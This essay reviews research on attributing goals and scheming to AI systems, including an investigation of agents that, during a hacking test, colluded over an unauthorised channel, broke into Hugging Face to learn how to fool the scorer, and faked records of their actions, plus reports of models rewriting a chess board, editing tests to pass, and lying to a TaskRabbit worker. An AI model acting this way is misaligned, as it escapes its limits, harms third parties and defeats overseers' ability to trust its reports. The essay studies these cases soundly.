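The stakes are highest when the supposed goal is hidden. AI safety researchers say a model is *scheming* when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users don't want. By 2025 several papers had reported signs of this. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this work repeats the mistakes of an earlier search for minds like ours. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and take the risk of scheming seriously.

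In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs from American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Nobody could say how surprising this seemingly new phrase was, because nobody had counted how often her two-sign combinations made no sense.

Herbert Terrace, who taught a chimpanzee called Nim to sign, eventually recorded and counted everything and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" just repeated a request for an orange. A simpler explanation was that Nim kept signing until he got what he wanted.

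Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in research on scheming. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a study of models cheating at chess, the definition of a hack included making an unexpected move, which might just be a bad move. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the study's main claim about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

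In many experiments, researchers also give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish some maths problems and to shut itself down, and treat it as alarming when the model sometimes follows the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it also learns that another is better, but nobody would consider that a threat to humanity.

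Critics also object to some of the vocabulary. One paper found that models can often tell whether a transcript comes from a test, and concluded that models "know when they are being evaluated". But recognising a test in someone else's transcript is different from recognising that you are being tested yourself.

One objection they try to answer is that scheming could be catastrophic, so we should accept weak evidence and act early. They reply that letting the stakes influence how we read evidence leads to groupthink and damages the field's credibility. We can act early without lowering the standard of evidence. A developer can reasonably take precautions against something that is only 10% likely without calling it established.

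They respond less convincingly to the objection that an agent can scheme while following instructions. They reply that this would be much less worrying than a model forming harmful goals by itself. That may be true, but someone who carelessly tells an agent to succeed at all costs can still suffer if it deceives people on her behalf.

They concede that the comparison with apes is imperfect because AI models are improving quickly. Another difference helps their case. Terrace had only one chimpanzee, Nim, but researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which makes good control conditions much easier to set up. Arghal and colleagues used such controls in their mazes, and one of them, Mario Giulianelli, is also a co-author of the ape paper.

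### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. They explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by using one specified weakness in a target program. The agents did not know at the start that many of these tasks were impossible (30 to 40%, by the test developers' estimate).

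OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (the software that grades the test), and not by a wish to steal the answers.

This case avoids some of the problems that Summerfield and colleagues criticised. It involves hundreds of agents, and nobody wrote a story to tempt them into attacking Hugging Face. Their original instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, although some agents may have treated messages from other agents as new instructions.

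The best evidence about motive is that the agents already had a way to work out the flags. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have stopped. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got each flag and reject any obtained improperly. They spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags. It is hard to explain this work without mentioning their false belief, just as it is hard to explain which song Paisia plays without mentioning what she missed.

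The agents' written reasoning is the other main evidence. The investigators had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's reason or reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
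| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had both of the top two motives, so these counts don't show which mattered more. When the AI systems picked one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they note that the two motives are often hard to tell apart. An agent might read another agent's records to find out how the scorer had treated that other agent.

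GPT-5.6 Sol did the labelling, and it was also the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced it. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, models that had used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning only 20 to 30% of the time.

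The agents did well on the obstacles test, one of the four, since they kept trying new approaches when others failed. But the 700 agents ran on two models and read one another's messages, so they are far from 700 independent observations. Nobody repeated the episode with different instructions, either. If OpenAI had told the agents that the scorer checked only the flag, an agent that cared about the scorer as a means of passing should have submitted its flag and stopped, while one that simply liked breaking into things would have carried on.

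The investigators couldn't run this experiment because they had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use the model either. The published evidence comes from messages and transcripts, not from altering anything inside the models.

Understanding the scorer was also only a means to something else. Passing the test seems an incomplete explanation, because some agents deliberately ran experiments that would probably make them fail, to get information for the others. One OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this, but the investigation did not cover the effects of training. The report is therefore evidence of what most of these agents were trying to do that week, and much weaker evidence of what the same models would pursue elsewhere. Even that week,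 at least one agent considered the attack, reasoned that it was malicious and did not take part.

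## How these intuitions affect trust and prediction, and whether messages change them

The owner of the delivery business can't investigate her coding agent every time she gives it a new kind of job. Like most users, she tries it on a few tasks, decides what it is good at, and relies on it for other tasks. Whether that goes well depends on how she generalises from each success or failure.

### From one answer to the next

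People often infer what someone can do from another skill that person has shown. This usually works because human skills tend to go together. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can almost certainly add. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected nearly 19,000 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task.

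For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't revise their estimates. When they did, they seemed to consider how related the two questions were and how hard each one was. A program trained on their judgments predicted more revisions after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). One participant explained that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

One of the questions describes a person who earns $10,000, spends $8,000, and saves $10 of every extra $100. To answer it, one has to see that the person saves a tenth of any extra income, even though a fifth of the present income goes unspent. People who saw a correct answer became more confident that the same model could work out this:

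((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

The result is −3. Llama-2, a model that Meta released in 2023, got the economics question right and the sum wrong.

The inference would have been sensible about a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all people can do the sum. Of those who can, 60% also get the economics question right, while those who can't are mostly guessing and get it right 25% of the time. A correct answer to the economics question then raises the probability that someone can do the sum from 50% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.125), or about 71%. But if the two skills are unrelated in a model, it is equally likely to get the economics question right whether or not it can do the sum, so the probability should stay at 50%.

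Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can therefore do worse in practice. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user has ten questions of each type. She correctly works out that the first model is good only for arithmetic, gives it those ten questions, and gets ten right answers. The second model impresses her with its multivariable calculus, so she gives it all thirty questions and gets twenty right answers and ten wrong ones. She is worse off with the second model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

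The researchers then compared the answers of eight models with what people would expect of each. GPT-4 matched expectations best for users willing to rely on any answer that seemed more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who insisted on being 99% sure. This suggests that its successes made people overconfident. However, all eight scores were close together at the 99% level (0.379 to 0.392). The expectations also came from the trained program rather than directly from people.

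A small extra survey compared models with humans, using chemistry and logic questions. Participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, but not which. Their confidence predicted the people's other answers better than the models'. Since they couldn't tell the two apart, they had to use the same assumptions for both, and those assumptions fit people better. The human answers came from only 15 people, so this is suggestive at best.

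### Easy for people, hard for the machine

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, trace part of the problem to how people think about difficulty. We treat failure at an easy task as strong evidence that a person lacks ability, and success at a hard task as equally strong evidence that they have it. This reasoning works only if the tasks most people find hard are also hard for whoever we are judging. ChatGPT 3.5 didn't meet that condition on 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for human test-takers, but its mistakes were unrelated to how hard humans found the problems.

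Participants who predicted ChatGPT's results expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. As problems got harder, their expectations fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a human (0.32 against 0.65), so they didn't treat it quite like a person. Given ChatGPT's actual results, their expectations shouldn't have fallen at all.

The same habit can drive users away from a good product. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a parenting chatbot whose answers are mostly useful. Other parents had rated all these mistaken answers as equally useless, but some of the mistakes were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for instance, advice about where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice about baby food is bizarre. Trust fell 75% further among parents who saw the bizarre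 mistakes, and only 39% of them chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. Yet bizarre mistakes have the advantage that parents will notice them.

These experiments used models that are now well out of date, and a leading model today could easily do the sum that Llama-2 got wrong. But a model's uneven behavior can still mislead people. On ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 rarely broke the rules on short problems but did so most of the time on tasks from real software projects, so a user who had watched it only on short problems would have been unpleasantly surprised. She might also have been slow to correct her expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

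### Expecting an AI to choose as you would

More recent studies have measured what people think an AI system will choose, as well as what they think it can do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, the economists He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) gave participants choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing with others and strategy. Participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for close predictions.

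On every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average participant's choice than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also tended to predict whatever they had chosen themselves. The economists describe both errors with one formula:

prediction = ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average human choice) + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Here ρ measures how far people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r measures how much of the real difference between the AI and humans they anticipate. Someone with accurate beliefs has ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose the average person would put $40 out of $100 into a risky investment, the AI would put in $70, and a cautious user $20. If the user has ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.2, she expects the AI to invest (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 40) + (0.2 × 30) = $36, about half of what it will really invest.

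Oddly, improving the AI can hurt such a user. Suppose that deciding for herself costs her the equivalent of $22 in time and effort. Letting the AI decide would cost her $100, because its choices suit her badly, but she expects it to cost only $25. She decides for herself. The developer then improves the AI, so that the real cost falls to $80 and the cost she expects falls to $20. Now she delegates, and ends up $58 worse off. (Anyone who was already delegating gains from the improvement.)

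Participants with more experience of AI didn't make more accurate predictions. When the economists repeated the experiment with predictions about other people instead of GPT-4o, participants projected their own preferences about as strongly but were much more accurate. Future models may choose more as people expect on average, but errors from self-projection will be harder to get rid of, because people who project different preferences onto the same model can't all be right about its answer to the same question.

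Researchers who use language models as stand-ins for human participants can make a similar mistake. If a model's answers match people's in one scenario, they may expect a match in related scenarios too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that the model may have matched people only because the first scenario was in its training data. It cites a review of 53 such studies, only one of which had compared models with people on new scenarios.

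### Intelligence, feelings and advice

We might expect people to follow a system's advice if they think highly of its abilities, but it is less obvious what they will do if they think it has feelings. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) studied how both beliefs relate to trust in 410 US adults. Participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own. They also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness.

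On average, participants rated ChatGPT 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. When the advice contradicted their answer, they switched 58% of the time. Participants who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence switched more often, while those who credited it with more experience switched slightly less often. A single score for how humanlike ChatGPT seemed would have combined these opposite relationships.

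Participants who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious reported trusting it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more willing to take its advice. Surveys that measure only self-reported trust in a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to what people will do with its answers.

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that attributing intelligence increased trust, but they measured these beliefs without trying to change them. Someone who has had good answers from ChatGPT will probably both call it intelligent and follow its advice. The study's questions were also factual, and feelings are of little use in answering those. A user who wants advice about her divorce might prefer a system that she thinks can feel sad.

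The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right only 62% of the time, about as often as the people receiving it, so it didn't improve their scores. Those who happened to get worse advice still followed it about as often as everyone else.

### Machine, tool or companion

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether videos of up to five minutes could change people's beliefs about the minds of language models. The researchers based each video on one of Dennett's stances. The machine video explained how a language model generates text, the tool video explained what such models are good for, and the companion video presented them as social partners with intentions of their own. All three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, and all explained that models learn from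 data.

In the first study, run in November 2024, 470 Americans without specialist knowledge of AI watched either one of the videos or no video. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The researchers used factor analysis to sort the capacities into three groups.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
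| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that includes having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How humanlike the models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, so participants may partly have been repeating what they had heard. But the difference remained when Chen and colleagues left those five out, so people had apparently drawn further conclusions from the general idea of a companion.

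The machine and tool videos didn't lower the ratings compared with no video. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, since people who didn't watch the companion video rated them 1.62 on average, on a scale that starts at 1. Ratings of cognitive capacities had plenty of room to fall but didn't. People who learn how a model produces text may simply see no reason to deny that it can reason or remember.

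The tool video did affect trust. People who watched it rated their trust in the models' output at 4.77, compared with 4.31 after the companion video, even though the companion video made the models seem most intelligent. This does not fit well with the idea that seeing a system as intelligent makes people trust it. One possible explanation is that the companion video also led people to attribute more feelings to the models, and in Colombatto's experiment, people who attributed more feelings to the system took slightly less of its advice. A video about useful tasks may also simply make a system seem more useful.

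In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, including some right and some wrong ones. In one self-contradictory answer, Theta said people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said the authorities had completely banned diving there.

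The companion video again raised the capacities people attributed to language models, but participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen, if any. The groups differed only on answers that contradicted themselves. Everyone relied on these less, but the drop was larger among people who had watched the machine video. They agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its inconsistent ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all participants.

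That effect is modest, and rejecting inconsistent answers did not necessarily lead people to the right one, because inconsistent answers were as likely to be correct as consistent ones. Still, most people would want a user to slow down when an explanation contradicts itself. The machine video seems to have encouraged this, even though it had no detectable effect in the first study on what people thought a language model's mind was like.

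### Changing only the words

Critics of words like "thinks" and "hallucinates" often assume that they mislead readers about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests videos on YouTube. The articles came in two versions with the same content. One version, for example, included the claim that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them".

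Before and after reading, participants gave their opinions on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether it is good for society. Hou and colleagues analysed the changes with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the same data. A factor of 5 in favour of "no difference" means the results were five times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. With both technologies combined, the Bayes factors favoured no difference between the two versions on twelve of the thirteen measures and were inconclusive on the other.

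To check whether their questions could detect a change in opinion, the researchers gave the other 97 participants articles warning of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. There was very strong evidence that these readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and lost some confidence in safety testing. This makes the lack of an effect of wording on those two opinions more convincing. But even the catastrophe articles produced no clear change in views on responsibility, jobs or loss of control, so it's harder to tell whether wording has no effect on these views or whether a single session of reading rarely changes them.

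The articles about catastrophe may also have led people to describe a chatbot in more human terms. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and elsewhere in the same analysis they call a slightly larger one weak.

These results don't necessarily contradict Chen's, because the two experiments changed and measured different things. Chen and colleagues changed the whole message, telling some participants that language models could be companions, and then asked what mental capacities such models have. Hou and colleagues changed only the wording of their message, and asked about responsibility, control and AI's effects on society. Someone who read the articles that said "think" might have attributed more thinking to language models without changing her mind about jobs. Someone who watched the companion video might have credited a model with intentions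 and still held the company responsible for any harm. To find out which difference matters, researchers could ask people who have read Hou's articles to rate Chen's 40 capacities.

In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to ChatGPT or to a human, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. On problems that people find easy, humans succeeded 78% of the time and ChatGPT 66%. On problems that people find harder, humans succeeded 23% of the time and ChatGPT again 66%. For about half of the participants, the AI had a name, its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the instructions described it in the active voice. The rest saw a nameless "black box".

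When participants chose at the end who would do ten more problems of each kind, 34% of those who saw the humanlike version gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% of those who saw the black box. The best choice was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which 55% of the humanlike group and 73% of the black-box group did. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are rough. Giving everything to the AI was also only slightly worse than the best choice, with about 13 expected correct answers out of 20 instead of about 14. But the result suggests that presentation can affect decisions when more than the wording changes and when people have to predict a system's performance rather than give an opinion about AI.

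### Can people learn a mechanism instead?

Removing a chatbot's name doesn't give people a better explanation of what it does. The most encouraging evidence that they can learn one comes from biology. In 2014 Kelemen and her colleagues published experiments in which they taught natural selection to children aged five to eight, using a picture storybook about invented animals called pilosas. Pilosas catch insects with their trunks, which are thick in some animals and thin in others. When the insects move into narrow underground tunnels, the pilosas with thin trunks get more food, live longer and have more young, who tend to have thin trunks too. Over many generations, thin trunks become normal.

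Children learned to explain the change in this way, could apply the explanation to other animals, and still understood it three months later. This is a better result than in Kelemen's earlier study of pointy rocks, where a physical explanation changed only the oldest children's preferences. However, children in the rock study had to choose between a cause and a purpose, while the storybook study mainly tested whether they could give the new explanation.

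A child who can explain how pilosas came to have thin trunks may still feel that the trunks are thin so that pilosas can reach insects. Kelemen's experiments with scientists who had to answer quickly suggest that purpose explanations can survive years of training, although critics interpret those results differently. The storybook studies show that children can learn a mechanism early, but not that it replaces the intuition about purpose.

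The usual short lesson about AI, that a language model predicts the next word, is a poor equivalent of the pilosa story because it doesn't explain the behaviour that makes people talk about wishes and hidden natures, such as a coding agent rewriting its tests. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists treating next-word prediction as a complete explanation as one of the six, since it leads people to dismiss what a model can do once it is connected to tools.

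A lesson closer to the pilosa storybook would follow a coding agent through several rounds of training and show that editing the tests becomes more common because it leads to a pass more often than fixing the code does. Like the storybook, it would include variation, a reason one variant does better, and gradual change.

Macrine recommends changing how AI systems present themselves instead of educating their users. She argues that people keep responding to a chatbot as a social partner even after they accept that it has no inner life. Some apologise to a coding assistant for giving it unclear instructions. The black-box experiment gives her some support, since a plainer presentation led to better decisions. But Chen's machine video was a short lesson, and it made people more careful with contradictory answers. Neither experiment measured the response Macrine has in mind, a momentary feeling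 that somebody is there, which a user can have while still checking the answer.

Researchers could test whether people have understood a lesson about AI training by asking them for predictions instead of definitions. People might watch an agent honestly repair three small programs, then estimate how likely it is to edit the tests in a large project where honest repairs usually fail. Those who have only learned to say "reward" instead of "want" would probably give the same estimate as before the lesson, while those who have understood it should ask what the agent's training rewarded when honest repairs failed.

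## Purpose, intent and essence in policy debate and law

Lawmakers who think somebody programmed a coding agent to edit its tests will probably look for a careless programmer, while those who think the agent wanted to cheat may worry more about how to restrain it. Knowing how many lawmakers hold each view would help, but researchers have rarely asked them.

### What policymakers believe

The few surveys of legislators mostly cover how they use AI and who should regulate it. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll that 40 members of the Ohio General Assembly answered in March 2026. 3% thought people should avoid AI, and 38% were undecided about whether the government should use it more. Democrats mostly wanted federal regulation (73%), while Republicans leaned towards state regulation (40%, against 28% for federal). The article mentions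 no question about how AI systems work or whether they have goals.

A larger study by Schiff, *How new issues become polarized*, uses answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states, but it examines how AI becomes a partisan issue. In earlier, slightly more relevant research, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff found that stories about AI's social, ethical and economic effects persuaded state legislators as effectively as expert information did, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). A vivid story about a runaway agent might therefore influence a legislator as much as a technical report on the agent's training, though nobody has tested that.

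The rest of the evidence, from speeches and documents, is indirect. A senator may pick a word because it will make the news, and a law's wording is often a compromise.

For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) collected 40 policy documents on AI from governments, companies and other organisations. They used documents because policymakers are harder to reach than researchers. Of the definitions they found, 57% compared AI to human thought or behaviour, and 15 of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. AI researchers preferred definitions based on how well a system performs a task or follows rules of inference. In a survey of 86 researchers, 65% chose a definition of that type over one that compared AI to people.

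Human-centred definitions of AI do not show that policymakers think machines have minds. The Alan Turing Institute, for example, defines AI as making computers do things that would require intelligence if humans did them. Someone who is certain that computers have no intentions could accept that definition. Krafft and colleagues were more concerned that such definitions would draw attention to imaginary future machines and away from systems already in use, such as licence plate readers. That concern is now dated, because systems that converse and carry out long tasks are also in use.

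In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a Chatham House paper, Holland Michel (2023) reviewed national AI strategies and found that many assumed AI could eventually do anything that takes human intelligence. He replied that AI "is not actually intelligent", and pointed to language models that could write a passable school essay but made unpredictable errors. That part of the paper has become dated, because the models have since improved a great deal. He also advised officials to notice when a policy rests on an assumption and ask what would follow if the assumption were false. This advice applies equally well to the assumption that AI is not intelligent.

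### Two kinds of purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, distinguishes an AI system's intended purpose from its objectives. People often confuse the two when they ask what an AI system is for. The *intended purpose* is the use that the provider (the company that develops the system) intends for it. The objectives appear in the Act's definition of an AI system, which is a system that works out "for explicit or implicit objectives" how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions.

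The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) set out the difference. The developer states explicit objectives and encodes them directly, for instance as a reward for the system to maximise. Implicit objectives are unstated, but an observer can deduce them from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. They may come from the training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. Both kinds are internal to the system. The intended purpose is external and includes where and how people are supposed to use the product.

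The Commission gives the example of a company's virtual assistant. Its objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with its work. Achieving that purpose also depends on things outside the model, such as the instructions staff receive.

These terms fit the invented coding agent well. Its intended purpose is to write and repair the delivery company's software. Its explicit objective during training was a high score for passing tests. If it keeps rewriting the tests that it can't pass honestly, an official could infer that it has an implicit objective of getting the tests to pass by any means. She could use all these terms without assuming that an engineer wanted the edits or that the agent has a mind.

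Deducing an objective from behaviour is roughly what interpretationists do. The Commission does not explain how to choose between objectives that fit the same behaviour. Its example is also rather optimistic, since accuracy is the objective the company would like the assistant to have. If training rewarded answers that human raters liked, the assistant's implicit objective might be closer to sounding accurate.

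The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the basic distinction between a system's objectives and its intended purpose comes from the Act's introductory text, which allows the two to differ.

### Eleven definitions of an agent

Osmond and Jego (2026) think regulators misunderstand AI agents more seriously than this. In *Mind the Gap*, they compared eleven frameworks with documentation from six companies that develop agents, and sorted the mistakes they found into four types.

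| Alleged mistake | Example | Osmond and Jego's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Describing software in human terms | New South Wales: agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide" | A language model predicts tokens |
| Defining agentic AI as several agents working together | European Data Protection Supervisor | One model is enough if it runs in a loop and can use tools |
| Treating autonomy as a matter of degree | EU AI Act: "varying levels of autonomy" | Adding the loop changes the kind of system |
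| Confusing stored text with learning | Bank of Singapore: "memory and learning" | The weights stay fixed, and software adds old text to the prompt |

Of the eleven sources in the survey, only the AI Act is binding legislation. The others are mostly guidance, but include an academic paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. The survey is therefore better evidence of how institutions talk about agents than of how the law treats them.

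The second correction is convincing, because the harm an agent can do depends much more on its tools than on how many models are involved. The fourth is right about the weights, but an agent that consults last week's notes may behave differently this week, so a regulator could have good reason to test it again. It makes sense to speak of degrees of autonomy, because agents that all run in a loop can differ in how many steps they take before a person has to approve something.

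The objection to human terms is weaker, since predicting tokens doesn't rule out planning. Osmond and Jego themselves define an agentic system as one that "pursues defined goals" by "perceiving context, planning" and acting, which are nearly the same verbs they criticise New South Wales for using.

### Do a prompt and tools fix an agent's purpose?

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warned that an agent's purposes might be too broad. Osmond and Jego reply that an agent's purpose is "strictly bound by the system prompt" and by the tools its developer lets it use. They argue that if an agent reads personal data it doesn't need, the developer failed to restrict its access.

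They may have misread the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In data protection law, a purpose normally belongs to the organisation that uses the data, and a careless company can easily give its agent too broad a job.

Prompts and tools also limit an agent in very different ways. An agent without permission to open a customer database can't open it unless it gets round the restriction. A system prompt only makes some behaviour less likely. For example, o3 still cheated on ImpossibleBench under the strictest instructions.

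Osmond and Jego accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they object to a proposal for agents that would check their plans against an international treaty and refuse to break it. They argue that this is only "advanced prompt engineering" and that the agent might still produce the forbidden action. If so, a system prompt can't strictly bind an agent either.

Technical restrictions can fail too, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. Osmond and Jego could answer that OpenAI should have isolated its agents better. That may be a reasonable view of who was responsible, but it makes their claim impossible to refute. If they attribute every such failure to badly set limits, their claim can't help anyone predict when an agent will exceed its limits.

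Their criticism of the AI Act seems to conflict with this position. In it, they stress that agents find "novel, unprogrammed paths" to an objective and conclude that developers can't foresee any of the steps in between, which they think undermines a law based on intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The two positions are compatible if the goal is fixed and only the route varies. But an agent that rewrites its tests has not found an unusual route to working software, since the software still doesn't work.

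A kind of harm can be foreseeable even when the way it happens is unpredictable. The owner of a guard dog can foresee that it might bite a visitor without knowing which one. Now that experiments on test editing have been published, a developer can hardly claim that it never thought of the possibility.

Osmond and Jego's practical advice doesn't depend on these arguments. Officials can inspect an agent's permissions, its isolation from other systems and the software around the model, all of which affect what it can do. Osmond and Jego also identify a difficulty with assigning responsibility. If a company takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live customer database, the company has created most of the danger itself. Osmond and Jego argue that the Act gives no clear way to divide the liability in such a case.

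### "Instructions", not intent

James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, wants people to stop talking about what AI intends. In a 2026 essay for the centre, he objects to stories in which AI "escapes" or "goes rogue". Nobody says that a Tesla has gone rogue when it fails to recognise a stop sign. In his view, machines have no intent, only "instructions", which people sometimes write badly.

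His best point is that a company facing liability can say its agent went rogue and present itself as a victim of the accident instead of its cause. The experiments on blame suggest that this excuse works less well than he fears, since people who blamed an AI heavily also blamed a negligent developer. But those participants read stories that described the negligence. In a real case someone has to look for it, and talk of a rebellious machine could discourage them.

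Lewis defines intent as a machine independently deciding to act in its own interests, and says that this has never happened. We don't require that much to call a person's act intentional. A clerk who shreds a file because her manager told her to has shredded it intentionally, even if she gains nothing from it. So even if Lewis is right that no AI system has interests of its own, some may still act intentionally in the everyday sense.

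He also claims that AI's mistakes are "either coding errors or the absence of rules" about how to write code. Test editing is a counterexample. It can become more common during training without any error in the code, and some agents do it even when researchers have explicitly forbidden it.

Lewis's claim would be much more plausible if "rules" included standards for choosing training tasks and rewards. Calling these failures "coding errors" would still be misleading, because inspectors who took the phrase literally would examine the source code when they should examine what the developer rewarded.

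Lewis accepts that a program may design its own course of action, but he insists that it is "ultimately carrying out human instructions". The EU's AI Act, by contrast, distinguishes systems that can work out how to produce an output from those that operate automatically on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and it covers only the former. Some programs built on human knowledge still qualify, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis, because they draw their own conclusions from what experts have encoded.

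Lewis is more convincing about cybersecurity. He thinks the main risks come from old problems such as poor password control, badly configured systems and unpatched flaws, which AI tools can exploit faster. The OpenAI incident partly supports his view. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the agents also got into accounts on four other services using exposed credentials. Protecting those credentials better would have helped, regardless of what the agents were trying to do.

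### How senators described the agents

The language that Lewis dislikes is common in Washington. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to OpenAI in September 2026 about "AI models going rogue" and described the agents' behaviour as "autonomous collusion and subversion of human oversight". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent a separate letter about reports of wider attempts to evade safeguards, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) used similar terms, describing concern about programs "eluding human control".

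These phrases suggest that the agents were trying to defeat the people in charge of them. Hawley cited the investigation by METR and Redwood Research for the scale and coordination of the attack. But the same investigators judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

"Collusion" is a fair word for what the agents did, since they cooperated through a message board that nobody had authorised. "Subversion of human oversight" may describe an effect better than an aim, because an agent that fakes a record to pass a test makes oversight harder whether or not that is its aim. MeriTalk reports that the agents looked for ways to hide or change the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained fake records of this kind, though METR considered the faking small in scale.

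On 30 September Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on the incident, titled "Rogue AI", where he talked about AI much more as Lewis would like. He summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it", Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Krishnan (2026) quotes him comparing AI to any other faulty product whose maker has to pay for the harm.

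Talk of rogue AI evidently didn't make Hawley less willing to hold its developer liable, though one senator's case doesn't show that Lewis is wrong about the effect on others. Hawley used both ways of speaking within a month, so a politician's choice of words is poor evidence of what he thinks AI is.

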